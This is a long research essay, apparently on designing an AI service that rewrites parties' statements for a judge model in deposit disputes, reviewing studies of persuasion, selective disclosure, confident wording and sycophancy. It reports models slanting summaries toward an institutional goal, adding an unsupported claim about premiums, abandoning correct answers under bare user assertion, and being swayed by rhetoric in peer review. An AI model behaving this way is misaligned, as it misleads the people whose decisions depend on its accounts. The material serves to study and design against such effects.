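On the main set, explanations did not make two strong models less likely to reject wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation, 67.7% with a plain one and 64.6% with a persuasive one. For GPT-5.6 Luna the figures were 28.1%, 38.5% and 39.3%. These results are weak grounds for using one of these models without the rewriter. Luna answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly itself, and it became more accepting on a second set of images. Gemini was steadier and reacted least of all the models to a mismatched explanation. That steadiness helps when there is a picture to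 check. In a dispute, though, the parties' explanations may be most of the evidence, and a judge model that barely reacts to them may be ignoring the parties.

### A lower bar, or worse judgment?

When a judge model accepts more wrong answers, it may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have become more likely to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two possibilities. The first step is to convert each rejection rate into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and lower rates become negative numbers.

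The criterion, *c*, is the average of the two *z*-scores, for wrong answers rejected and right answers rejected. A lower *c* means a lower bar for acceptance. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the first *z*-score minus the second. A higher *d′* means that the judge model separates right answers from wrong ones better. The mean figures for no explanation and a plain explanation give:

| | *z*, wrong answers rejected | *z*, right answers rejected | *c* | *d′* |
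|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | −0.460 | 0.537 |
| Plain explanation | −0.533 | −1.145 | −0.839 | 0.612 |
| Change | | | about −0.38 | about +0.08 |

The judge models lowered their bar for accepting right and wrong answers alike, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. On average across the judge models, the criterion fell by 0.39 and discriminability rose by 0.04. The uncertainty range for the change in discriminability is −0.16 to +0.26, so a small gain or a small loss is possible.

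Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judge models accepted almost enough extra right answers to offset the extra wrong ones. A designer who tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no problem. The flip rate can also mislead if it counts only wrong answers that went from rejected to accepted. A judge model that rejects 80 wrong answers and later accepts 40 of them has a flip rate of 50%, and so does one that rejects 4 and later accepts 2. The raw rejection rates for right and wrong claims should be reported alongside the flip rate.

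In a deposit dispute, a lower bar means that the judge model is more likely to accept Mara's account if it is fluent, whether or not she is right. If Jon submits an equally plausible account, the two effects might largely cancel, but they will not if he submits only two lines or nothing. JUPE has no opposing party, so it cannot show whether the effects cancel, and a test designer should include disputes in which one side says very little.

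### Better points or better phrasing

Suttle and Lillis tested two sides against each other, using fifteen real cases on which an appeal court had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that competent lawyers disagreed, so these cases have no agreed right answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Each of the twenty judge-model set-ups then read the facts and one argument from each side, and named a winner. The advocates took sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the arguments made no difference. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time, depending on the judge model.

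To test whether the stronger advocates were winning on content or form, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write some arguments from the facts alone and others with a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If the weaker advocates lost because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The gap narrowed in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount.

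They then had two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy given the summary. Under each of four judge models, both advocates won more often with the summary than without it, taking between 51% and 68% of the cases. Only one of these eight results was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.004), but the results are not fully independent, because the four judges read arguments by the same two advocates. The gain was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, as one would expect if the summary supplied points it had missed.

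Better points help, but the weaker advocates remained clearly weaker even with those points available. Some of the remaining gap could come from phrasing that a neutral rewrite would remove. Some could come from which point the advocate led with or how well they connected a point to the facts, and much of that would survive. The number of arguments also swayed some judge models: Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer, and the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. A rewrite that keeps every claim would also keep the difference in the number of arguments.

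Asking experts which arguments deserve to win may not be a reliable way to sort good persuasion from bad. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and say which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The judge models evidently responded to something that the graduates did not value, but two annotators are too few to identify it.

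The test's designer should therefore not rely on one expert's rating of argument quality. Additions whose effect nearly everyone would agree on, such as the signed check-out report, are a more reliable check. Pairs that differ by one good argument are still worth running, but several people should first agree that the argument is good.

### Facts that persuade people

People also respond to being given many specific claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues) found that chatbots that made more checkable claims in a conversation tended to change people's views more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of how chatbots persuade. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then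 discussed it with an AI model.

In one experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theory and raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the next, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by 4.55 points instead of 11.9. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory. When it did argue, its effect was 64% as large as before. It made about a dozen relevant, checkable claims per conversation in both experiments.

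Most of the theories were false, so a collection of mostly true claims moved people towards a false conclusion. The participants talked with the model live, with no opponent to answer it. Costello and colleagues also did not vary the number of facts, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of density. Still, both the human results and the information-dense explanations in JUPE suggest that much of a statement's persuasive force comes from claims that a neutral rewrite has to keep.

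### Testing the cases that already went well

The school maths answers discussed earlier are consistent with this, since about nine in ten were still badly marked after being rewritten in a standard style. One answer in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues shows why new wording may not help. A student made an early algebra error, and an expert gave the answer 2 marks out of 14. The judge model identified the error and labelled it major, but still gave 11 marks because it credited the later steps that followed from the mistake. Its marking policy was wrong, and rewording the answer would not have changed that.

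They rewrote only answers that the judge model had misjudged, so the judgments could only improve or stay as bad. The test therefore doesn't show how many correctly judged answers the model would have misjudged after the same rewrite. A test set for a dispute service needs to include cases that the judge model already decides correctly. The designer also needs to rerun the unchanged statements, to separate the effect of the rewrite from luck.

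## Selective facts, order and emphasis

Mara writes in her second sentence that her photographs of the kitchen, bathroom, living room and hall show no damage. Suppose another tenant, Ana, rented an identical flat, left no damage and photographed the same four rooms, but her phone died before she reached the bedroom. If Ana submits the same sentence, it is true for both tenants.

If Mara and Ana submit the same sentence, the rewriter can't treat them differently. Its wording may vary from run to run, but both tenants have the same chance of getting each version. When the judge model reads the rewrites, the sentence therefore helps Mara as much as Ana on average, although only Mara's flat has a burnt carpet. A better prompt or a larger model would not change this. By the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, a rewrite based only on the statement can't contain more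 information about the flat than the statement did.

Letting the rewriter use general knowledge would not solve this. Most flats have a bedroom, so it could add "The tenant does not mention the bedroom." But it would add the same remark to Ana's statement, so the two tenants would still look alike. The remark is more useful as a question to the tenant. Giving the rewriter Jon's statement or the check-in inventory would add information, but the judge model could read those documents itself.

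### What four clean photographs show

How much the photographs prove depends on how the reader thinks Mara came to send those four. Suppose the flat has five rooms, and it is equally likely that one room is damaged or that none is. If one is damaged, it is equally likely to be any of the five. Because the starting odds are even, the chance of damage after seeing the photographs is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the probability of receiving exactly four clean photographs if a room is damaged and *b* is the same probability if none is.

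| What the reader assumes | *a* | *b* | Chance that a room is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four rooms are a random choice | 1/5 | 1 | 17% |
| Mara chose four rooms that look good, and any tenant would send four | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Nine in ten tenants with no damage would send all five | 1 | 1/10 | 91% |
| Every tenant with no damage would send all five | 1 | 0 | 100% |

If the four rooms were picked at random, four clean photographs are good evidence that the fifth room is clean too, because a single damaged room would have appeared among them four times out of five. If Mara chose the rooms, the photographs prove nothing about the fifth, since she could have found four clean rooms whether or not it was damaged. A reader who thinks a tenant with nothing to hide would photograph every room will take the missing photograph as a sign of damage.

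All of these readers could be looking at the same neutral rewrite, but a careless rewrite can make matters worse. "Photographs of the kitchen, bathroom, living room and hall show no damage" keeps the factual claim but omits that the photographs are Mara's. A reader might then assume an inspector took them, and move from 50% towards 17%. The rewrite should always state who produced a piece of evidence and, if the original statement includes this information, who selected it.

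A designer can test which of these readers the judge model resembles by giving it two versions of one dispute, one in which the tenant chose which rooms to photograph and one in which an inspector chose four at random. If the model gives both sets of photographs the same weight, it is not accounting for the tenant's selection.

### When silence gives the bad news away

The idea that a reader will treat a missing photograph as a bad sign comes from economics. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. The salesman may withhold facts or be vague, but he can't lie, either because the buyer can check his claims or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows what the salesman wants. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase.

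The salesman can always tell the buyer everything, so he will make a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. This means the buyer is never too pessimistic. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports also can't be too optimistic on average. Since there is no excess pessimism to offset excess optimism, he is never too optimistic either, so the reports hide nothing relevant.

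The same logic applies to tenants. Suppose readers assumed that every tenant who sent no photographs had an average flat. Tenants with perfect flats would do better by sending photographs. Once they did, the average among the silent tenants would be lower, and those with nearly perfect flats would want to send photographs too. This would continue until only the tenants with the worst flats gained nothing by sending photographs, and readers would infer from a tenant's silence that the flat was among the worst.

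The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." When a reader can't verify this, and tenants sometimes lack a photograph for innocent reasons such as Ana's flat battery, a gap is weaker evidence of damage. A reader who treats it as proof will wrong the innocent tenants. If half of the tenants with undamaged flats would send only four photographs, the chance of damage given four photographs is 67%, not 100%.

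Length limits also weaken the inference. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a dispute service accepts at most four photographs, Mara and Ana both send four clean ones, and a sensible reader stays at 50%. Capping the number of exhibits to keep the parties equal therefore also makes selective facts harder to spot.

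The reader also has to be suspicious enough about what a party leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they received repeated feedback. A judge model that decides a dispute and is never shown what a party left out gets no such feedback. A designer would have to test whether current models are more sceptical than the people in that experiment.

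### Five ways to slant the same facts

Selection is one of several ways to slant a true account. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured five of them. They wrote 160 cases in which someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing a health plan. Each case has six facts, three in favour and three against. Twelve model set-ups each summarised the facts twice, once with instructions that asked only for decision support and once with instructions that gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The facts and their order in the prompt stayed the same.

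Positive values in the table mean that the goal moved the summary in the institution's favour or, for specificity, that the summary lost more numbers. The changes are averages over the twelve set-ups. The scales differ, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable.

| Measure | What it captures | Average change | What a neutral rewriter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whether the summary includes more favourable facts than adverse ones | 0.006 | Nothing, because it doesn't have the missing facts |
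| Emphasis | How much of the text goes to favourable facts | 0.056 | Cut repetition and padding, but not extra claims |
| Ordering | Whether favourable facts come first | 0.106 | Put claims in an order set by a rule |
| Specificity | How many of the source's numbers are missing | 0.016 | Keep the numbers it receives, but not restore lost ones |
| Framing | Whether the wording favours the goal | 0.202 | Remove most of the slanted wording |

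Even with a goal, the models rarely dropped facts. Their summaries included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. All twelve models moved favourable facts earlier, and the change was statistically significant for eleven. It amounts to reversing about one of the nine possible pairs of a favourable and an adverse fact, so that the favourable one comes first. Framing changed significantly in all twelve, equivalent to one passage in five changing from neutral to favourable wording. Emphasis shifted significantly in seven.

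In one case, a model given the goal of raising enrolment in a health plan described the yearly limit on what the family would pay as "just $8,900". It also presented the plan's refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net", and added that this kept premiums low, which was not among the facts it was given. A neutral rewriter can delete "just" and restore the plain description of the exclusion, but it would keep the remark about premiums because that is a factual claim.

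People also noticed the slant. Giannouris and colleagues had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries, half from the top of the distortion scores and half from the bottom, without telling them which summary in each pair was written with a goal. In 56% of their judgments on the high-scoring pairs, the annotators found that the summary written with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted, compared with 14% on the low-scoring pairs.

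The near-perfect selection scores are weak evidence about disputes, because each model received six short facts and had room for all of them. Mara decides what to disclose before any model sees her case. If she asks an AI model to write her statement and doesn't mention the burn, the statement will be selective even if the model includes every fact it has. The cases were also invented, and a small model scored the framing, agreeing with a manual check on 79 of 100 passages. Most models showed almost no distortion in the legal cases, so statements written for a dispute may be less slanted than the averages indicate.

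A rewriter told that it is helping the tenant may slant the rewrite in the tenant's favor, so the prompt should not put it on anyone's side and should include an explicit instruction to be balanced. When Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, the framing shift in two small models fell from 0.185 to 0.065 and from 0.234 to 0.087. This was a large improvement, but some slant remained.

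Order is easier to correct than emphasis, but a rule for ordering has side effects. Suppose Mara truthfully wrote "In April Jon said he would keep the deposit. I had complained about the boiler in March." A chronological rewrite puts the complaint first, which makes the threat look more like retaliation, though neither version contains that claim. Sorting claims by issue would separate the two facts, but it would make Mara's point harder to see if Jon was retaliating.

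Evening out the emphasis causes a similar problem. If a rewriter gives each claim one sentence of about the same length, the burn on the carpet and a missing light bulb get equal space.

### True facts and unsupported conclusions

A judge model can draw a wrong conclusion from true statements by inferring a connection that nobody stated. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events on Twitter. Fourteen models read sets of posts and judged whether they supported a rumour. The posts' factual content matched the source records, and none of them presented the rumour as established.

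Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts mentioned 13 people alongside reports of a hostage-taking, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Further review helped little. When five runs of a model voted, they still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge model that read the posts and all five runs' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. All the runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may accept fewer rumours.

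A designer can't find the misleading facts just by looking for the influential ones, because good evidence can be influential too. With a smaller collection of posts, Hu and colleagues removed the single post that most raised a model's belief in the rumour. On average this reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of the sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But in invented worlds where they controlled all the facts, models responded similarly to posts that really did prove the conclusion.

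Checking support directly worked better. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether each post establishes the claim by itself or only makes it more plausible. If the posts strongly favour the claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the model. Four models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims with and without the monitor. It raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new sets of posts with fictional names.

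Some of that gain may just be caution. The models with the monitor also had the option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour. Because two-thirds of the claims were rumours, a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66.4%. On the posts with fictional names, the models scored 68.3% to 76.8% with the monitor, not far above that. A dispute service would need to know how many well-supported claims the warnings led a model to reject.

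The monitor also checks one post at a time, which is a serious limit in a dispute. If Ana had sent photographs of all five rooms, they would together show that no room was damaged, but no single photograph would. A check on individual items could wrongly flag her claim as unsupported. The check needs to identify which parts of a conclusion the combined evidence covers. For Mara's claim that the flat was spotless, it would find evidence for four rooms and none for the bedroom, so the judge model could avoid treating evidence about four rooms as evidence about the whole flat.

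### The other side's reply

The most direct remedy for selective facts is to let the other party respond. Jon knows about the burn and has every reason to mention it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985 working paper, published as a journal article in 1986) examines when competition between parties brings out the relevant information. A reader who is well informed and understands the parties' motives may not need competition, while competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed reader. But the reader needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of the article's conditions by saying that all the relevant information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

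In a deposit dispute that condition often holds, because damage helps Jon and its absence helps Mara. Even a reply that doesn't mention damage is informative. Suppose the judge model estimates a 50% chance that a room is damaged after seeing Mara's photographs, and a landlord in Jon's position would report real damage nine times out of ten and never invent any. If Jon replies and mentions no damage, the chance falls to 9%. If he never received Mara's statement, it should stay at 50%. A service should therefore record whether a party had a real chance to reply, and tell the judge model.

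Sometimes both parties want the same fact hidden. Suppose Mara had a lodger who burned the carpet, and Jon's mortgage did not allow lodgers. Mara might keep quiet because she is responsible for her lodger, and Jon because he broke the terms of his mortgage. The judge model's input would then include the burn but not how it happened.

Jon may also lack the time, skill or money to answer well. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing evidence is costly, adding another informed party can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each party discloses less when it expects the other to disclose more. Mara and Jon might each hope the other will pay for a professional cleaning report, so neither pays. This is less likely if submitting evidence is cheap and quick.

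The reply should respond to both Mara's original statement and the rewrite. Jon may recognise from her exact words what she has avoided saying, and the rewriter could change the wording that reveals it.

### Questions about the gaps

A service can also ask tenants, "Please upload a photograph of every room, or explain why you can't." A missing photograph is then stronger evidence of damage. Suppose that without the request, two in ten tenants with undamaged flats would send all five photographs. By the earlier formula, the chance of damage given four clean photographs is then 56%. If the request raises the share to nine in ten, the chance rises to 91%. The invitation to explain protects Ana, who can say that her phone died.

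Somebody has to know what to ask about. A room-by-room form works for deposits because every flat has rooms, but it would not cover the lodger. A model could read a statement and suggest questions specific to it, such as why the photographs leave out the bedroom. Questioning only one party would give the other an advantage, so a service should put comparable questions to both. An explicit question makes Mara either disclose what she left out or lie about it, and a lie is easier to penalise than an omission.

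A service could end the form with "I know of no damage that I have not mentioned." Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify such a statement, but Mara's signature would not prove it true. Signing would still make it riskier for her to keep quiet about the carpet.

### Half-truths and partial quotations

Under the common law of misrepresentation, a half-truth, meaning a statement that is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out, can count as a false statement, though silence alone usually doesn't. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court made the same distinction for a rule against securities fraud. The rule covers a company that leaves out an important fact only if the omission makes its statements misleading.

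If Mara had submitted no photographs, she would have been silent about the bedroom. Her four photographs, next to the claim that the whole flat was spotless, come closer to a half-truth because they suggest that those four rooms are representative. A dispute service could adopt the same rule in its terms and penalise statements that a party knows to be misleading. But somebody has to discover the burn and show that Mara knew about it, so the rule would do more to deter half-truths than to detect them. The service would also need the original statement to decide whether it was misleading, because the rewrite may give a different impression.

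Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Since December 2023 the rule has also covered unrecorded spoken statements, and it applies even if the added part would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay. If Jon had texted "The flat looks great apart from the bedroom carpet" and Mara quoted only "The flat looks great", Jon could insist that the rest be introduced with her quotation instead of waiting for his turn to present evidence.

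Rule 106 would not force Mara to add a photograph of the bedroom, because it covers only the missing parts of statements. It also depends on Jon noticing the cut, which a neutral rewrite can make harder. "The tenant states that the landlord said the flat looked great" does not show that Mara was quoting from a longer message. The rewriter should therefore keep quotations word for word and identify their source, and the service should ask for the full message. Software can then compare the quotation with the full message and show the judge model the words Mara left out.

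## Confident claims

A complete statement can still mislead by sounding more certain than its writer has reason to be. Suppose Mara, a tenant, blames the building for a damp patch in the hall. She could write "The wall leaks" or "The wall may leak". The first is false if the wall is sound, but the second claims only that a leak is possible. A rewriter that turned both into "The tenant reports a possible leak" would therefore change the first claim. A faithful rewriter has to keep the difference, along with any advantage the bolder version gives.

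The party who makes the bolder claim sometimes deserves the advantage. Suppose 80% of tenants who write "leaks" turn out to be right, compared with 40% of those who write "may leak", and the two groups are the same size. If a neutral rewrite changes both phrases to "possible leak", a judge model can do no better than estimate 60% for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. But if many tenants write "leaks" whenever it would help them, the bold wording is weaker evidence, and the words alone don't show which tenants are doing this.

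### Bolder versions of the same paper

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of boldness affects academic peer review. They took 120 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, 20 from each of six bands of human rating, and removed the authors' names. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote each paper in full, with instructions to preserve its methods, findings and reported numbers. Most of the 4,080 rewrites changed one of six features of the writing in one of two directions, such as making claims bolder or more cautious. The others changed all six features at once, some of them over several rounds.

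Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the rewrites on a scale that runs up to 10, where 6 means the paper is acceptable. The table shows the average change from the original paper's rating, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two versions of the reviewing prompt.

| Feature | Pushed one way | Change | Pushed the other way | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on the comparisons the paper reports | +0.29 | Less emphasis on them | −0.30 |
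| Novelty stance | Bolder claims | +0.19 | More cautious claims | −0.35 |
| Scope | Broader claims about where the results apply | +0.14 | Narrower claims | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Signposted | +0.19 | Woven into the text | +0.05 |
| Technical register | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

Vocabulary and sentence structure, which a style rewrite evens out most thoroughly, made almost no difference. What mattered most was how strongly a paper stated its claims, how widely it applied them and how much it made of its evidence. A neutral rewriter has to preserve most of that, because changing "We are the first to do this" to "We are among the first to do this" changes the claim. A rewriter can remove some of the emphasis on evidence, such as the third mention of a good result, but not the result itself.

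Toning down a paper's claims of novelty lowered its score by 0.35 points, while strengthening them raised it by only 0.19, and claims about scope followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers may penalise appropriately cautious writing. A third of a point is small on this scale, but it matters near the pass mark. The share of ratings at 6 or above differed by 13 percentage points between the two versions of evidence framing, 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. The differences were also larger in the scores for soundness and contribution than in the score for presentation, so the reviewers were treating confident writing as a sign of better science.

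Li and colleagues did not require each rewritten sentence to mean the same as the original. The rewriters could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels, equations and code. Some rewrites may therefore have changed a paper's claims, which could partly justify a change in its rating. If the bolder versions did claim more, a faithful neutral rewrite would have to keep the stronger claims, so the advantage would still survive.

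A stricter prompt didn't help much. It required concrete evidence for high ratings and instructed the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. The average rating fell by 1.36 points, but the gap between the two versions of evidence framing grew from 0.46 to 0.72. The effects of rewriting didn't change in a consistent direction across the five reviewers. Adding "be sceptical of confident claims" to the judge model's prompt may lower its ratings without making it less easily swayed by confident wording.

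The choice of writing assistant also mattered. When the rewriters pushed all six features in the favourable direction at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. If Mara and Jon use different models to strengthen their statements, one of them may gain much more than the other.

### Confident words and confident users

Other studies disagree about whether confidence persuades models, partly because they measure different things. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models to judge whether each reply would change the poster's view. Replies with more definitive words, such as "certainly" and "nothing",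 were slightly more likely to change the real posters' minds (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no association). For the models' judgments, the odds ratio was 1.01, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

Models give way much more readily when the confident person is their own user. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with a different one. The models switched 84.5% of the time when the user simply wrote "The answer should be C", but only 56.1% of the time when the challenge gave a full line of reasoning in neutral language. Even when their first answer was right, they abandoned it 75.7% of the time after the bare assertion. The difference between the two kinds of challenge may not be entirely due to confidence, because only the neutral challenges included an instruction to take the earlier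 analysis into account.

A judge model in a dispute usually reads both sides together, which is safer. When Kim and Khashabi presented the two answers side by side and asked the model to choose the more accurate one, it chose the challenger's answer 43.6% of the time. This format also had the largest gap between the share of wrong answers the model corrected and the share of right answers it abandoned, at 24.6 points, compared with 17.1 for the bare assertion.

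If a service lets parties object to a draft decision, passing Mara's objection to the judge model as the next message in a conversation recreates the setting in which assertion worked best. It would be better to start a new run in which the judge model reads both parties' statements and the objection together.

How sure the user sounds also affects how far a model gives way. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added remarks such as "Maybe it's A" or "It's certainly A" to moral dilemmas, debate questions and pairs of answers to compare. They measured how many times as often six models chose an option when the remark favoured it as when the remark opposed it. This ratio generally grew as the user sounded more certain. When the remark took the form "Consider that…", the ratio for Llama 4 Scout was about 2 with "maybe" and about 68 with "certainly". There were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku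 4.5, which tended to move away from the user's view on debate questions when the user was certain.

Confident wording can raise or lower agreement, depending on the grammar of the sentence. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got 27 points more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" and did better in 103 of the models. Part of the gap may arise because a model can agree that either name might be better. But "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" got 24 points more agreement than the neutral question and did better in 105 of the models.

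Asking for reassurance can also work, although it doesn't convey confidence. In a test with unsupported personal statements, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found in *SyPS* that a plea for reassurance raised agreement by about 22 points.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues counted definitive words anywhere in a third party's reply, while the other experiments mostly varied how committed the model's own user was to the answer. A neutral rewriter can delete many definitive words, like the "absolutely" in "absolutely spotless", without changing a claim, but it can't delete a party's commitment to a conclusion. So the confident wording it can remove may be the part of confidence that affects a judge model least, which fits the peer-review results. Nobody in these experiments was a party to a dispute, though, and a party's commitment will probably have a smaller effect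 than a user's.

A rewriter should also express certainty the same way for both parties. Parikh's results suggest that writing "The tenant is convinced that the wall leaks" for Mara and "The wall is dry, according to the landlord" for Jon could favour one of them through phrasing alone.

### Turning statements into questions

A more radical option is to remove the assertion altogether. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions that had no agreed answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. For each question they generated ten assertions, five for the claim and five for its opposite. Each set of five included a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…"), a conviction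 ("I am convinced that…"), and third-person versions of the belief and the conviction ("The user believes that…"). Together with the original questions, this made 440 prompts.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to the matching assertions scored 24% of the scale higher. Among the assertions, convictions produced the most sycophancy, then beliefs, then plain statements.

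Dubois and colleagues read this as an effect of certainty, but certainty can't be the whole explanation. "I believe that the wall leaks" is a weaker claim than "The wall leaks", yet statements of belief produced clearly more sycophancy than plain statements. The models may have been responding to a person's visible stake in the answer. If so, "The tenant firmly believes that the wall leaks" could persuade a model more than "The wall leaks".

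They then tried several ways to reduce the effect. The figures below come from their statistical model and are not points on the 15-point scale. Lower figures mean less sycophancy.

| What happens to the user's assertion | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The prompt tells the model to respond without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turns the assertion into a question, then answers it | 0.16 |
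| A separate model turns it into a question and passes the question on | −0.55 |

The last method worked best, probably because the answering model received a question that showed no sign of the user's opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar's filter also worked better when the model received the filtered text without the original.

Attributing the view to someone achieved much less. When the model restated "I believe" as "the user believes", the estimate fell only from 1.42 to 1.19, while telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. The standard opening of a neutral rewrite, "The tenant states that…", is a similar attribution, so a designer shouldn't expect it to neutralise much of the tenant's confidence.

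Turning statements into questions has a serious drawback in a dispute. Mara says that the flat was spotless and Jon might say that it was filthy, but both claims become "Was the flat clean when the tenant left?" That question would show the judge model what the parties disagree about, but not who says what. This hardly matters in a chat about couples and languages, where the user's opinion isn't evidence, but Mara's account is evidence because she was there.

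The method is more useful for stating the issues. The service could write each issue as a question and list both parties' claims and evidence under it. It should take the questions from the tenancy agreement, not from either party's statement. A question like "Was the flat absolutely spotless?" sets a standard that Mara may fail even if she did everything the agreement required.

The experiment's relevance here is also limited because models generated the prompts, each conversation had one turn, and none of the questions had a clear right answer. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly change a user's meaning.

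### Rewriters that lose the "may"

Language models tend to make claims sound more certain, so a rewrite may strengthen a party's claims even when its designer wants to preserve their certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. When they rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper reports, the figure reached 75% for two models. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

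These rates depend on judging which of two texts is more certain, which is difficult. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, made these judgments, and Belem and colleagues checked them against those of 129 people. The model matched the people's average judgment better than a typical individual did, but the people agreed with one another only weakly, so some of the smaller shifts may depend on who is judging.

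Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A dispute can easily involve several rewrites. For example, Jon might draft his statement with an AI model, the service might rewrite it, and another model might condense the case file for the judge model. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

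Summaries also lose limits on scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that broadened conclusions by dropping quantities ("many patients" becomes "patients"), putting past results in the present tense, or turning findings into recommendations. For full articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. In a dispute, the same broadening could turn "The boiler failed twice in January" into "The boiler fails".

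Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy didn't stop it from broadening conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee had it summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion. When they asked for a simple summary, 65 of the summaries contained one, and when they asked it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. This may not hold for neutral rewriting, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and summarising is a looser task than restating every claim.

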